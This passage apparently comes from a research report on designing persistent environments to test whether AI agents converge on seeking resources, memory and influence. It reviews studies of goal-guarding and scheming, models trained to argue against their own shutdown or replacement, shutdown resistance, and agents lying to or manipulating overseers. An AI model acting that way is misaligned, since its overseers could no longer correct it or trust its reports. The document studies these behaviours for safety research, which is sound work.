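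*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model starts every call with only the text it is given, so without stored records an agent retains nothing from earlier episodes. Developers therefore add external memory. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) lists several methods, including written feedback that the software feeds into later episodes, a growing library of skills, and notes that the agent itself chooses and indexes. If this memory persists across episodes, an experimenter can test for cognitive enhancement, because the agent can give up some reward now to learn something it will use later.

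Whether the agent's weights change between episodes matters for goal-content integrity, an agent's protection of its present goals. More training is the main threat to a goal that training produced, so an agent whose weights stay fixed throughout the chain has no need to protect its trained goal. If the experimenter keeps training the agent between episodes, an agent that knows this may have reason to behave so that the updates don't change its goal. Carlsmith (2023) calls this goal-guarding in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He doubts that it would work reliably, because training may keep altering a model's goals however well the model performs. Updates also make results harder to interpret, because an agent that gathers more resources in episode 8 than in episode 2 may be planning further ahead or may simply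 have learned that gathering is rewarded.

If other agents remember earlier episodes, the environment can test whether an agent seeks influence over them. Influence over others isn't on Bostrom's list of five instrumental goals, but trust, favours and debts can work much as resources do. If a trading partner remembers a broken promise, the agent has a reason to keep its promises, and if an overseer remembers a false report, the agent has a reason either to be honest or to lie more carefully. If everyone forgets at the end of each episode, the agent's reputation has no value in later ones.

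| What persists | What becomes testable | What a reset removes |
|---|---|---|
| The world's state | Gathering resources, building tools, tampering with shutdown controls | Everything the agent gathered, built or disabled |
| The agent's memory | Paying now for knowledge that helps later | Whatever the agent learned, unless it is also in the weights |
| The agent's weights, under continued training | Protecting the trained goal from change | The threat to the goal, and any skill learned along the way |
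| Other agents' memory of it | Building trust, keeping promises, hiding misdeeds | Reputation, favours and grudges |

Each of the four items can either persist or reset, which gives sixteen combinations. Six would be enough to answer most questions: one where everything persists, one where everything resets, and four that each reset a single item. For example, if an agent hoards materials just as much when the world resets, it isn't hoarding them for later episodes.

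Accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work must actually carry over between episodes, because a model can cite them even when they don't exist. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from example answers to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown or replacement came up, the models objected by citing all three. One model, playing a university help desk during an account migration, recommended keeping itself available throughout, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The models had learned these arguments in training, and conversations of at most eight turns could not show whether they would act on them in a world where the context and relationships were real.

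### Where does an episode end?

Experimenters usually choose a natural unit as the episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. He contrasts it with the incentivised episode, the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. Its length depends on which consequences can affect the updates to the model's weights. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode may be far shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after training ends can affect the updates.

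A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivised episode ends. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could come to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and if both goals earn the same reward, training doesn't directly push the model away from the longer-term one. Training does penalise a model for giving up coins within the ten minutes to get more afterwards. Carlsmith worries that a model that understands this might avoid such trades during training and still keep its long-term goal.

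Longer episodes extend the period that training directly pressures a model to care about, but that period still ends with the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained on month-long episodes could have reason to join an attempt to seize control of its own reward if it would benefit within the month, but training puts no direct pressure on it to care about the following year. He suspects that long episodes still make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, though he finds part of this intuition hard to justify.

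The definition is unclear in some cases. A manager might reward a model today for decisions she expects to be profitable next year. A model that really aims at long-term profit could then earn the most reward today, even though no update depends on next year's accounts. Carlsmith still counts long-term profit as a beyond-episode goal here, and admits that a precise definition is tricky. One reader objected that the concept is confused, and that Carlsmith rules out by definition some things that may only be rare. Despite this objection, it is still useful for the designer of a persistent environment to find out, for each action, which later rewards affect the training.

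### Two experiments called "multi-episode"

Suppose an agent goes through a chain of ten episodes in a workshop. In any episode, it can give up 3 points to build a tool that earns 1 extra point in every later episode. The tool remains because the world persists between episodes.

An experimenter could train the agent on its total reward over the chain. Each action then gets credit for reward in both the current episode and later ones, which is a cross-episode return. (The discussion of horizons covers how an algorithm can assign that credit.) In Carlsmith's sense, this chain is one long episode with nine internal boundaries. The boundaries may still matter if, for instance, the task changes or the agent's context is cleared, but training directly rewards the agent for acting in one episode to gain reward in later ones. An agent that builds the tool in episode 1 gives up 3 points and gains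 9. Building it is worthwhile through episode 6, breaks even in episode 7 and loses points after that.

Alternatively, the experimenter could train on each episode's reward separately, without resetting the world between episodes. The tool would still be useful to an agent that cares about the whole chain of episodes. But building it lowers the current episode's reward by 3 points, and training credits the action with no other reward, so training should discourage building it in every episode.

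Both set-ups are multi-episode, but the same behaviour means something different in each. When agents are trained on the total reward, building early shows only that they learned what training taught them. The results would support instrumental convergence if agents with different final goals also adopted another means to power that never occurred in training. If capable agents trained this way don't, that counts against Goal Pursuit.

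When each episode is rewarded separately, the experiment tests whether short-sighted training produces lasting goals. An agent that builds gives up reward it was trained to seek for a benefit that training never rewarded, which would be striking evidence of a goal that extends beyond the episode. An agent that doesn't build is behaving as it was trained to, which is almost no evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis, because the thesis assumes the agent already has a lasting goal.

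The last episode of the chain trained on total reward allows a small version of the same test. An agent that knows the chain is ending and cares only about the chain should not build a tool in episode 10. If it does, it either has a goal that extends beyond the chain or builds out of habit.

### When training rewards more than it seems to

The set-up with separate rewards only works if training doesn't optimize for later episodes, and the reward function alone doesn't guarantee that. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two tiny environments to test this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were thinking of systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by learning what people like or by changing the audience until it is easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future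 inputs.

They separate three things that people often run together:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is pursued if the learner actually does it.

A recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users whenever some users are harder to predict than others. If its learning method doesn't take into account its effect on the audience, this incentive stays hidden from the recommender. Even if the method does reveal the incentive, the recommender may fail to pursue it because of limited data, limited capacity or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would almost certainly pursue it.

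The first environment is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero, and the loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the whole variance of the first number from the error one step later, so it reduces the total loss over time whenever that variance is above 0.25. A learner that minimizes only the present loss should never make this prediction.

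The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against itself over time. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that action and on its action in the round before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one should therefore cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, so the agent should value only the present reward and defect every time. The agent observes nothing, so it can't see what it did in the last round, even though that action carries over and affects its present reward.

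Ordinary learning methods behaved as intended in both environments and almost never revealed the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while each keeps learning. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by performance on the last step, overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The reward function and the discount rate stayed the same.

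With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, making the penalised prediction in the first environment and cooperating in the second. The rewards in the table show why selection can have this effect. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability *q* earns *q*/2 − 1/2 per round on average, so one that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −1/2. Each learner's own updates favour defection because they compare actions within a round, but the outer loop compares whole learners and can favour cooperators, which usually start from a better position because of their earlier cooperation.

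Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and ran a separate control for each. The outer loop might optimize over a longer stretch of time. Consistent with this, when they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The outer loop might also exploit a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. That could explain why population-based training revealed the incentive even when the interval was a single step.

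They isolated the correlation by using Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, and here the estimates covered only the present round. The learner took the action with the higher estimate, apart from some random exploration. In 10 of 30 runs, it failed by ending up cooperating most of the time, at rates of about 80% to 90% in the failures they plotted in detail. The effect still appeared when they extended runs from the usual 3,000 steps to 50,000.

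This learner does not plan ahead. After a period of cooperation, one defection earns 1/2 and makes defecting look good, but the next defections earn −1/2 each and make it look bad again. In the failed runs, the estimates for the two actions both stayed near −0.07. The result depended on a favourable start, in which the first round followed a cooperation and the learner had one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

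Anyone who runs a chain with separate rewards can introduce an outer loop without noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice an early game to do better in the last, this choice would favour the agents that did. Carlsmith expects such loops often to be much weaker than gradient descent. Still, an experimenter who picks the training run whose agents score best late in the chain is selecting for agents that give up reward early to gain more later. Choosing models by their scores in single episodes from a fresh start would be safer.

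### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. They trained several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates leaves a better starting point for the next learner in that copy but gets none of the benefit itself. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

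In both small environments, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It was least effective with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no swapped learner settled into cooperating most of the time.

Context swapping failed in a third environment, a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes a type of user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more shift than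 ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, so only fairly strong learners seem to have responded to the incentive. Context swapping hardly changed the rate or extent of the shift, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies can differ only in the last action, and the same policy is best in both. But each recommender shapes its own audience, so what works in one copy may be wrong in the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later tried another remedy in the same recommendation environment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They trained the agent only on effects of its actions that don't occur by changing users' preferences.

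For a test of instrumental convergence, context swapping is more useful as a control than as a mitigation. The experimenter can keep the world persistent and the opportunities unchanged, and alter only who inherits what the agent leaves behind. An agent that invests for its own later use should invest less when another agent will take over its workshop. The recommender result suggests swapping only between worlds in a similar condition, since an agent that arrives in a ruined workshop may do badly for reasons unrelated to incentives. The experimenter also has to tell a planning agent about the swap beforehand.

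However, swapping removes the incentive to invest only for some goals. It does so for an agent that wants its own score to be high, but an agent that wants as many bridges as possible to stand, whoever builds them, still has reason to leave good tools for its successor, at least if the successor also builds bridges. The designer has to predict the effect of swapping for each goal in the set before running the control.

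### A test on language models

These tests are awkward to apply to a language model because they were designed to compare learning algorithms, and a finished model has already been trained. The experimenter has to tell the model what counts as reward. Doing this in a prompt raises all the same problems as other prompted goals, while doing it through further training in the test environment changes the model under study.

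At the end of 2022, Murphy and Kinniment tried a simpler test for short-sightedness within generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It would be non-myopic in their sense if it chose a worse next token to get better ones later. They prompted a model to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B, one offensive and the other helpful, and measured how strongly it favoured either label. Since a bare letter isn't offensive, they reasoned that a model that avoided the offensive answer's letter must be taking into account the words that would follow.

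Over 1,088 such prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models that Murphy and Kinniment tested tended to avoid the offensive option. The corresponding GPT-3 models without the extra training showed almost no preference, and neither group showed much preference on 1,122 control prompts, in which both options were offensive or both were harmless. But Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a myopic model could do the same, because it may have learned to avoid a letter that stands next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a follow-up to check whether models avoid the letter more strongly when they will have to repeat the whole answer next.

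A commenter raised the related difficulty that a model has to predict the coming noun to choose between "a" and "an", so it must represent later words in some way. Murphy replied that this still helps the model predict the immediate word. A myopic model can therefore anticipate later words, and the evidence for a longer horizon would be that it predicts the immediate word less well in order to predict later ones better. The same standard applies to a chain of episodes, since an agent that predicts the next episode correctly may still do nothing to improve its results there.

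The experiment never got as far as testing separate episodes. Murphy and Kinniment mention such a test as an idea for later work, following a suggestion that two texts belong to the same episode if the model used one to produce the other. They would have been very surprised by a positive result from models of that generation. A positive result would also have more than one explanation. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) points to functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with others that reason as it does. A model that had learned this theory might do worse on the current example to make later ones more predictable, in effect cooperating with its own future copies, even though its training rewarded only next-token prediction.

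### Three hard cases

Persistence matters to the thesis only if it gives the agent something to gain. For a single decision, Farquhar and colleagues use the criterion that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a recommender, which can have an incentive to control users' opinions only if the content it shows influences those opinions and the opinions influence its objective. When a change to the world lasts into later episodes, the agent's earlier action affects those episodes, but the change won't necessarily affect the agent's reward.

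If an agent writes a notes file that survives every episode, it has persistent memory by a literal definition, even if nobody reads the file back. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the value that a memory retains, which is how much the best possible reader could reduce its losses by using it, from the value that an actual reader realises, which is missing when the file goes unread.

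In a worked example, a plan contains three decisions, and a mistake on them adds a loss of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. The right decisions depend on two independent facts, each as likely to be true as false. The first decision depends only on the first fact, the second depends only on the second fact, and the third should be "yes" only if both facts are true. With no record of either fact, the best plan has an expected loss of 3/8. A memory of the first fact alone could reduce that to 1/4, so it retains a value of 1/8. But if the reader falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing, the expected loss stays at 3/8 and the memory's realised value is zero.

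The extreme case is a file that is never read. It can't affect later reward, so an agent that keeps no notes doesn't contradict the thesis. An agent that keeps them anyway may believe that somebody will read them, or may do it from habit. The experimenter can check beforehand whether notes affect reward by replacing them with a blank file at the start of some episodes. If the score doesn't fall, the notes aren't yet improving it.

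The case is less clear when the world persists but the agent can't recognise that it does. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, the agent never sees the state its last action left. The incentive was still present, and an outer loop could reveal it by selection alone. An agent that acts by planning, by contrast, must expect when it stores materials that they will last and that it will come back to them. It doesn't need to recognise the store as its own work afterwards, because it can use the materials without knowing who left them. An experimenter who wants to test planning should therefore tell the agent that the world persists, let it confirm this in practice episodes, and ask it what it expects. Otherwise the agent may fail to invest because it wrongly believes that everything resets, which would be little evidence about its goals.

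In the last case, memory persists while the world resets, as when someone replays a game level with notes from earlier attempts. The agent keeps what it learns but loses the materials it gathers, so it has reason to explore but not to hoard. This environment is good for testing cognitive enhancement by itself, provided that the world resets to a similar state, since a map of one maze won't help if the next episode has a different maze.

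Resetting the world while the agent keeps its memory becomes misleading when the world contains people, or models playing them, who also forget. The agent could try one excuse after another on the same overseer, remember which one worked, and face no consequences for the failures. Manipulation would then look more attractive than it is among people who remember, so an experiment on influence should let both sides keep their memories or neither.

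## What makes a resource worth gathering?

A persistent world lets an agent keep resources, but the agent also needs a reason to want them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an agent that plans perfectly will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. Their model describes where resources come from and what an agent can do with them, which makes it more useful for designing resources than Turner and colleagues' later theorem, which compares positions by the states they lead to.

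### Regions and cheap lunches

The model divides the world into regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent has a pool of resources and splits it among the regions. What it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones, depending on the region's state. The next pool contains whatever the agent held back, plus whatever the regions returned:

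$$R^{t+1}=U^{t}\;\cup\;\bigcup_{i}T_i\!\left(R_i^{t},a_i^{t},s_i^{t}\right)$$

Here R is the pool, U is the part the agent held back, and T gives what region i returns when the agent assigns it resources Rᵢ and takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The agent can always do nothing, which needs no resources.

The agent's utility is the sum of each region's contribution, which depends on that region's final state. Leftover resources add nothing to utility. A resource can be anything that gives the agent more actions to choose from, including energy, a manufacturing technique or the means to reach a distant region.

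The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that returns everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. If a region the agent is indifferent to has a cheap lunch that doesn't tie up resources the agent needs elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy produces resources there. This result is weak, because skipping the plan may be just as good. But if the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy produces resources in that region.

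The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Suppose the agent's utility differs by at most Δu between the region's best and worst states. If the gain elsewhere is larger than Δu, every optimal strategy still produces resources in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. It can destroy any bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

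Suppose region A contains four 0s, region H contains any four bits, and the agent cares only about A. Without touching H, it can burn two of A's bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in H instead, it scores 4. Now suppose A starts with three 1s and one 0. Burning one bit from H brings the score to its maximum of 4, and the other three bits in H are useless. In *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter asked how sensitive the result was to changes in the toy model. In this example, changing three bits in A removes the agent's reason to burn more than one bit in H.

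To predict which region an agent will strip, an experimenter needs to know each region's current state as well as its weight. Suppose there are three regions of one bit each, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The first bit is 1 and the other two are 0. The agent needs one unit of energy to set the bit with weight 3. It gets a score of 4 if it burns the bit with weight 2, but only 3 if it burns the bit with weight 1, because the bit with the higher weight wasn't yet adding to the score.

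Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems unsurprising because people already use up things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He also points out that somebody has to choose the weights, and that if designers gave the region where humans live a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. This is a fair objection to using the model as a forecast, but it is useful to an experimenter, who can vary the weights. If an agent loses exactly 2 points for disturbing a region, it should leave the region alone when the resources there are worth 1 point elsewhere and take them when they are worth 3.

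Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is nearly omniscient. It is also outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Their model is therefore more useful for designing resources than for predicting what a language model will do with them.

### Five conditions for a useful test

An experimenter could set up a workshop that persists between episodes, where some agents build bridges, others build boats and others keep an archive. The experiment would test whether they all stock up on timber.

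To be worth gathering, timber has to outlast the episode and remain useful afterward. In the model, unused resources always pass into the next pool, whereas an ordinary reset would empty the pool. Timber that survives into an episode in which nobody builds anything has no use.

The resource must also serve many goals, which the experimenter can check by calculation beforehand. Archivists may need timber for shelves, but if timber is worth 10 points to the bridge builders and half a point to the archivists, a difference in how much they gather is not evidence against convergence. Choosing a resource with a similar value for every goal in the set helps avoid this problem.

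If a resource is always plentiful, the agent has no reason to store it, because it can fetch some whenever it needs to. Supply therefore has to be limited, either in total or when the agent needs the resource most. It also has to be limited relative to what the agent can use. In the second bit example, four bits were available in H, but the agent had a use for only one.

Gathering timber should immediately lose the agent a few points, since almost any agent may take timber when there is no penalty. The penalty separates agents that expect to use the timber from agents that pick up whatever they find. Varying it also shows how many points each agent will give up, which the experimenter can compare with what the timber is worth to that agent.

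Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't fully cover resources with a delayed return. They give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since panels take energy to make and later generate at least that much. But their formal definition requires every step to return at least what it used, so panels qualify only if they are made and return that energy within a single time step. For a resource that takes longer, the experimenter has to calculate the best plan directly.

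Finally, the agent should earn no reward for having the timber, either in the score or during training. In the model, utility depends only on the regions, so the pool has no value apart from its uses. If the score counts timber, gathering it is part of the final goal. Developers sometimes speed up learning by adding small rewards for useful intermediate steps, and an agent rewarded this way for stocking up may keep doing it out of habit.

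An optional sixth condition is rivalry, meaning that one agent's use of a resource leaves less for others. The classical argument doesn't require other agents, since an agent alone in the workshop has the same reason to store timber. But an experiment without other agents can't show whether an agent will take things that others need. The model developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only while doing so gains them more than taking resources by force or other means (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015).

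Rivals also make the results harder to interpret. An agent might hoard because it expects theft or wants to keep timber from a competitor, and the value of a stockpile then depends on what the other agents do. It makes sense to run the experiment with one agent first and add rivals as a separate condition.

### What counts as a real resource?

A resource can be real because it works inside the environment, like timber that an agent can build with, or because it has value outside, like money or computing time. The convergence argument depends only on whether the resource works inside the environment. An agent building a bridge has more use for simulated timber than for dollars it can't spend.

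A resource's value outside the environment matters if the agent's goal extends outside it, or if the agent dismisses everything in a simulation as a game. Computing time can have value both inside and outside the environment, because an agent that buys more of it can reason for longer about its next task, and that computing time costs someone real money.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested what happens when a resource stops working but still looks the same. They put six language-model agents in a world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each model call, and dropped out at zero. Three cybersecurity tasks a day earned agents 14, 22 and 34 units, but only if a program confirmed the solution. Agents could send messages, vote, compete for tasks and give each other energy. Nobody told them what economic strategy to follow.

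In the twelve main worlds, agents solved 62 tasks and earned 944 units. Daily upkeep alone came to roughly 2,370 units, so they relied mostly on their starting supply. They made 86 energy transfers, though two worlds had none. Of the 34 transfers to agents who couldn't cover their next daily charge, 32 raised the recipient's balance above that charge.

Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which energy was only symbolic. Agents could still see their balances and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and gifts that kept another agent going fell from 12 to none. This drop is consistent with agents responding to what a resource does rather than to its name.

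However, the agents kept competing for tasks, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access to work, even though the energy they earned from tasks no longer kept anyone in the world. Zhang and Shang see this as a shift from helping agents stay in the world to controlling scarce work. It could also mean that the models valued solving tasks, cared about the displayed balance or competed because the setting looked competitive. So competition over something scarce doesn't by itself show that agents want it for a further purpose.

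Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no tasks, where agents exchanged 83 messages but never transferred any energy. They conclude that messages, voting and a way to make transfers weren't enough to produce exchange without productive work. But all six agents dropped out because they reached a separate limit on model calls, and they all still had energy left. Energy wasn't what limited them, so they had little reason to trade it.

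Political office worked similarly to energy. In half of the main worlds, the elected agent assigned the day's tasks. In the other half, agents held the same elections but the software assigned tasks at random. Agents made ten promises of task access when the office carried authority and none when it didn't. A position can therefore be a resource too, if it changes what its holder can do.

### Businesses that run for a year

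*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains three simulated businesses that a language model manages for 365 days. In Vending, the model researches products, orders stock and sets prices. In Freelance, it looks for paid work while managing its energy and stress. In Operation, it runs a content platform whose users gradually leave unless it acts. The model has to discover some of the rules itself, such as how demand changes with the season.

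No model was best at everything. Gemini 3 Pro reached an average net worth of 11,272 in Vending, compared with 1,844 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude came first in Operation with an average of 1,595 daily users, compared with 1,404 for three human experts.

These businesses have much of what a persistent test needs. Money, stock and skills last for the whole simulated year, and early choices affect later ones. But a model in Vending is supposed to maximize net worth, so accumulating wealth is its final goal. Even buying stock barely affects its score, because net worth includes stock at its wholesale price and orders the model has already paid for.

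Vending is an open adaptation of Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson released in 2025 and followed with a second version the same year. Vending-Bench also evaluates a model by the finances of a vending business, including whether it goes bankrupt, so it has the same limitation as a test of convergence. Hu and colleagues also note that results vary widely from run to run in both the original and their version, so it would take many runs to detect a small difference in how much two agents save.

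Freelance has better candidates. The agent is scored on income, and lowering stress costs money now but lets it keep working later. Skills also help with future jobs without adding to the score directly, but they improve through successful work, so the agent doesn't have to give anything up to acquire them.

Memory is another candidate. By default, models could see only their last 128 steps, or about 32 days in Vending if they used all four daily actions. With an added memory of past events, Gemini 3 Pro's net worth in Vending rose from about 11,300 to 18,900. The experimenters supplied that memory for free. Selling it instead would test whether the agent pays for cognitive enhancement.

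An experimenter could turn Vending into a test of convergence by keeping its mechanics and changing the goals. One agent might try to keep a certain drink in stock on as many days as possible, another to serve as many different customers as possible, and a third to offer the lowest prices in the final month. Cash would help all three, but none would be rewarded for holding it. If they all built up reserves early in the year, that would be some evidence that agents with different goals pursue the same means.

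### Where does survival end and power-seeking begin?

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how values affect group behaviour in a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each agent starts with seven to nine units of resources and needs about one a day. Agents work in three factories, explore, give gifts, attack one another and propose factory mergers. They are prompted to embrace or reject one of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition or power.

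The resources meet several of the conditions well. Agents use them to survive, give gifts, merge and create new agents, and holding more also helps them win fights. An attack has a 50% chance of succeeding when both agents hold the same amount and a 95% chance when the attacker has three units more. A successful attacker removes the victim and takes everything it had.

Supply is also very tight. The original 25 agents need about 25 units a day between them, but the factories can produce that many only at full efficiency, which the production formula never quite reaches, so production can't support all of the agents indefinitely.

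Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs in three-day windows and count seven kinds of behaviour, including power-seeking and self-preservation as separate categories. Telling these two apart requires a cut-off, and a natural one is to count as power-seeking only what an agent gathers beyond its short-term survival needs. If upkeep is one unit a day, anything above three units in a three-day window would count as power-seeking.

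Every agent in this community starts above that level, so the rule has to apply to what agents acquire, not what they already hold. Even then, an agent with nine units may be gathering more because it expects production to fall short for weeks, or because a neighbour with twelve units could attack it. When resources also provide protection, no fixed amount separates gathering for safety from gathering for power. The cut-off would work better in a world without attacks, where the experimenter can calculate how much an agent needs to reach the end.

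Excluding self-preservation keeps a test of resource acquisition from counting behaviour that a test of survival would also count. It doesn't filter out instinct and habit to leave only planning, because self-preservation is one of the convergent instrumental goals.

Prompts that favoured power increased power-seeking and betrayal the most. Those prompts told agents that they valued control over resources and people, which made power a final goal, so this result is not evidence of instrumental convergence. The other nine values provide a better test. If agents that valued pleasure, tradition or benevolence also gathered far more than they needed, that would fit instrumental convergence, although their goals would still come from a prompt.

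### Agents trained to seek control

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek control directly. They define the empowerment of a state as the amount of influence an agent can have on the future from there:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{\pi} I^{\pi}(Z;S_{+}\mid S_0=s)$$

Z is a skill chosen at random, S₊ is a state the agent reaches later, and I measures how much an observer can learn from that state about which skill was used. An agent with eight equally likely skills has 3 bits of empowerment if each skill leads to a recognisably different result, and 2 bits if an observer can distinguish only four equally likely results.

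The method trains two policies together. One learns a range of skills with distinguishable results, which provides an estimate of how much control the agent has from each state. The other earns reward for reaching states where that estimate is high.

Ji and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. The agents learned to collect resources, stay alive and use tools. Early in training, they also built houses at night, when enemies appear. Nobody rewarded these behaviours individually, so they may look like instrumental convergence.

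But power was the agents' final goal. Ji and colleagues also measured empowerment over the inventory, leaving out health and hunger because an agent could otherwise earn reward for skills such as lowering its own health. Rewarding an agent for control over what it carries gives it a direct reason to collect things.

Survival and shelter were closer to instrumental goals, since a dead agent can't control anything. These behaviors show that one final goal can lead an agent to seek survival and shelter in Crafter. A test of convergence would need to check whether agents with other goals, such as exploring the map or planting saplings, also build houses. The empowerment estimate could still help the experimenter find positions of control to offer the agents.

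| Resource | Lasts | Serves many goals | Limited | Costs something now | Earns no reward by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in Vending (Hu and colleagues) | For one simulated year | Possibly, but all agents have one goal | Yes | Very little: it keeps its value in the score | No |
| Energy (Zhang and Shang) | For up to 25 days | Yes: agents need it to continue | Yes, in the worlds with tasks | Yes: attempting tasks uses energy | Unclear: most prompts told agents to survive |
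| Community resources (Zhang and colleagues) | For one run | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Not when the prompt favours power |
| Inventory in Crafter (Ji and colleagues) | For one game | Yes | Yes | Yes: time and danger | No: control over it is the reward |

### Points, expiring credits and paint

A number on a display that rises whenever the agent presses a button, but affects nothing else, isn't a resource, however long it persists. An agent that keeps pressing the button may have learned that points are usually good, or may have the number as its final goal. A useless counter is therefore a good control to place beside a useful resource. If agents collect both equally, the experimenter has no reason to think they gathered the resource because it was useful.

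Whether an expiring credit is worth gathering depends on how likely the agent is to need it before it expires. Suppose a credit costs 1 point and saves 2 points the first time a certain job comes up, and the job comes up in 20% of episodes. If the credit lasts for the next three episodes, the agent has a 48.8% chance of using it, for an expected saving of 0.98 points, slightly less than it cost. If the credit lasts for four, the expected saving is 1.18 points and buying it makes sense. An agent that plans should respond to that one-episode difference, or at least to a larger one. If credits expire at the end of the current episode, it shouldn't stock up for later.

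A bridge decorator that stores paint is acting instrumentally, but its behaviour isn't evidence of convergence if paint is useful only for decorating bridges, because the archivist and the boat builder have no use for it. Offering paint to all three is still worthwhile, because if only the decorator pays for it while all three pay for timber, the agents are distinguishing between what helps them and what doesn't.

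If agents can trade, a resource can be worth gathering even for an agent that has no direct use for it. Once the decorator will trade timber for paint, the archivist has a reason to collect paint too, and paint becomes a kind of money despite having only one direct use. The experimenter should therefore decide whether to allow trade before calculating which resources serve which goals.

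## How can a goal be trained into an agent instead of written in its prompt?

The workshop needs bridge builders, boat builders and archivists with different final goals. Writing a different goal in each prompt is the quickest way to set them up, but an agent told to build bridges and an agent told to build boats may share the final goal of following instructions. If they do, and both stock up on timber, the experimenter has observed only one final goal and learned little about convergence.

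A prompted agent can also gather timber without working out that timber is useful. It may be obeying what it takes to be a request to stock up. Or it may be playing an ambitious builder and gathering timber because ambitious characters in stories tend to hoard.

Even "follow the instructions" may be too simple a description of what these agents want. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the journal version of the shutdown study by Schlatter and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 trials. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more authority, so an agent that simply followed its most authoritative instruction should have been more likely to obey the instruction there.

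### The case for testing prompted goals anyway

Prompted goals are still worth testing because many people give agents goals through prompts, and an operator needs to know whether an agent will stop when told to.

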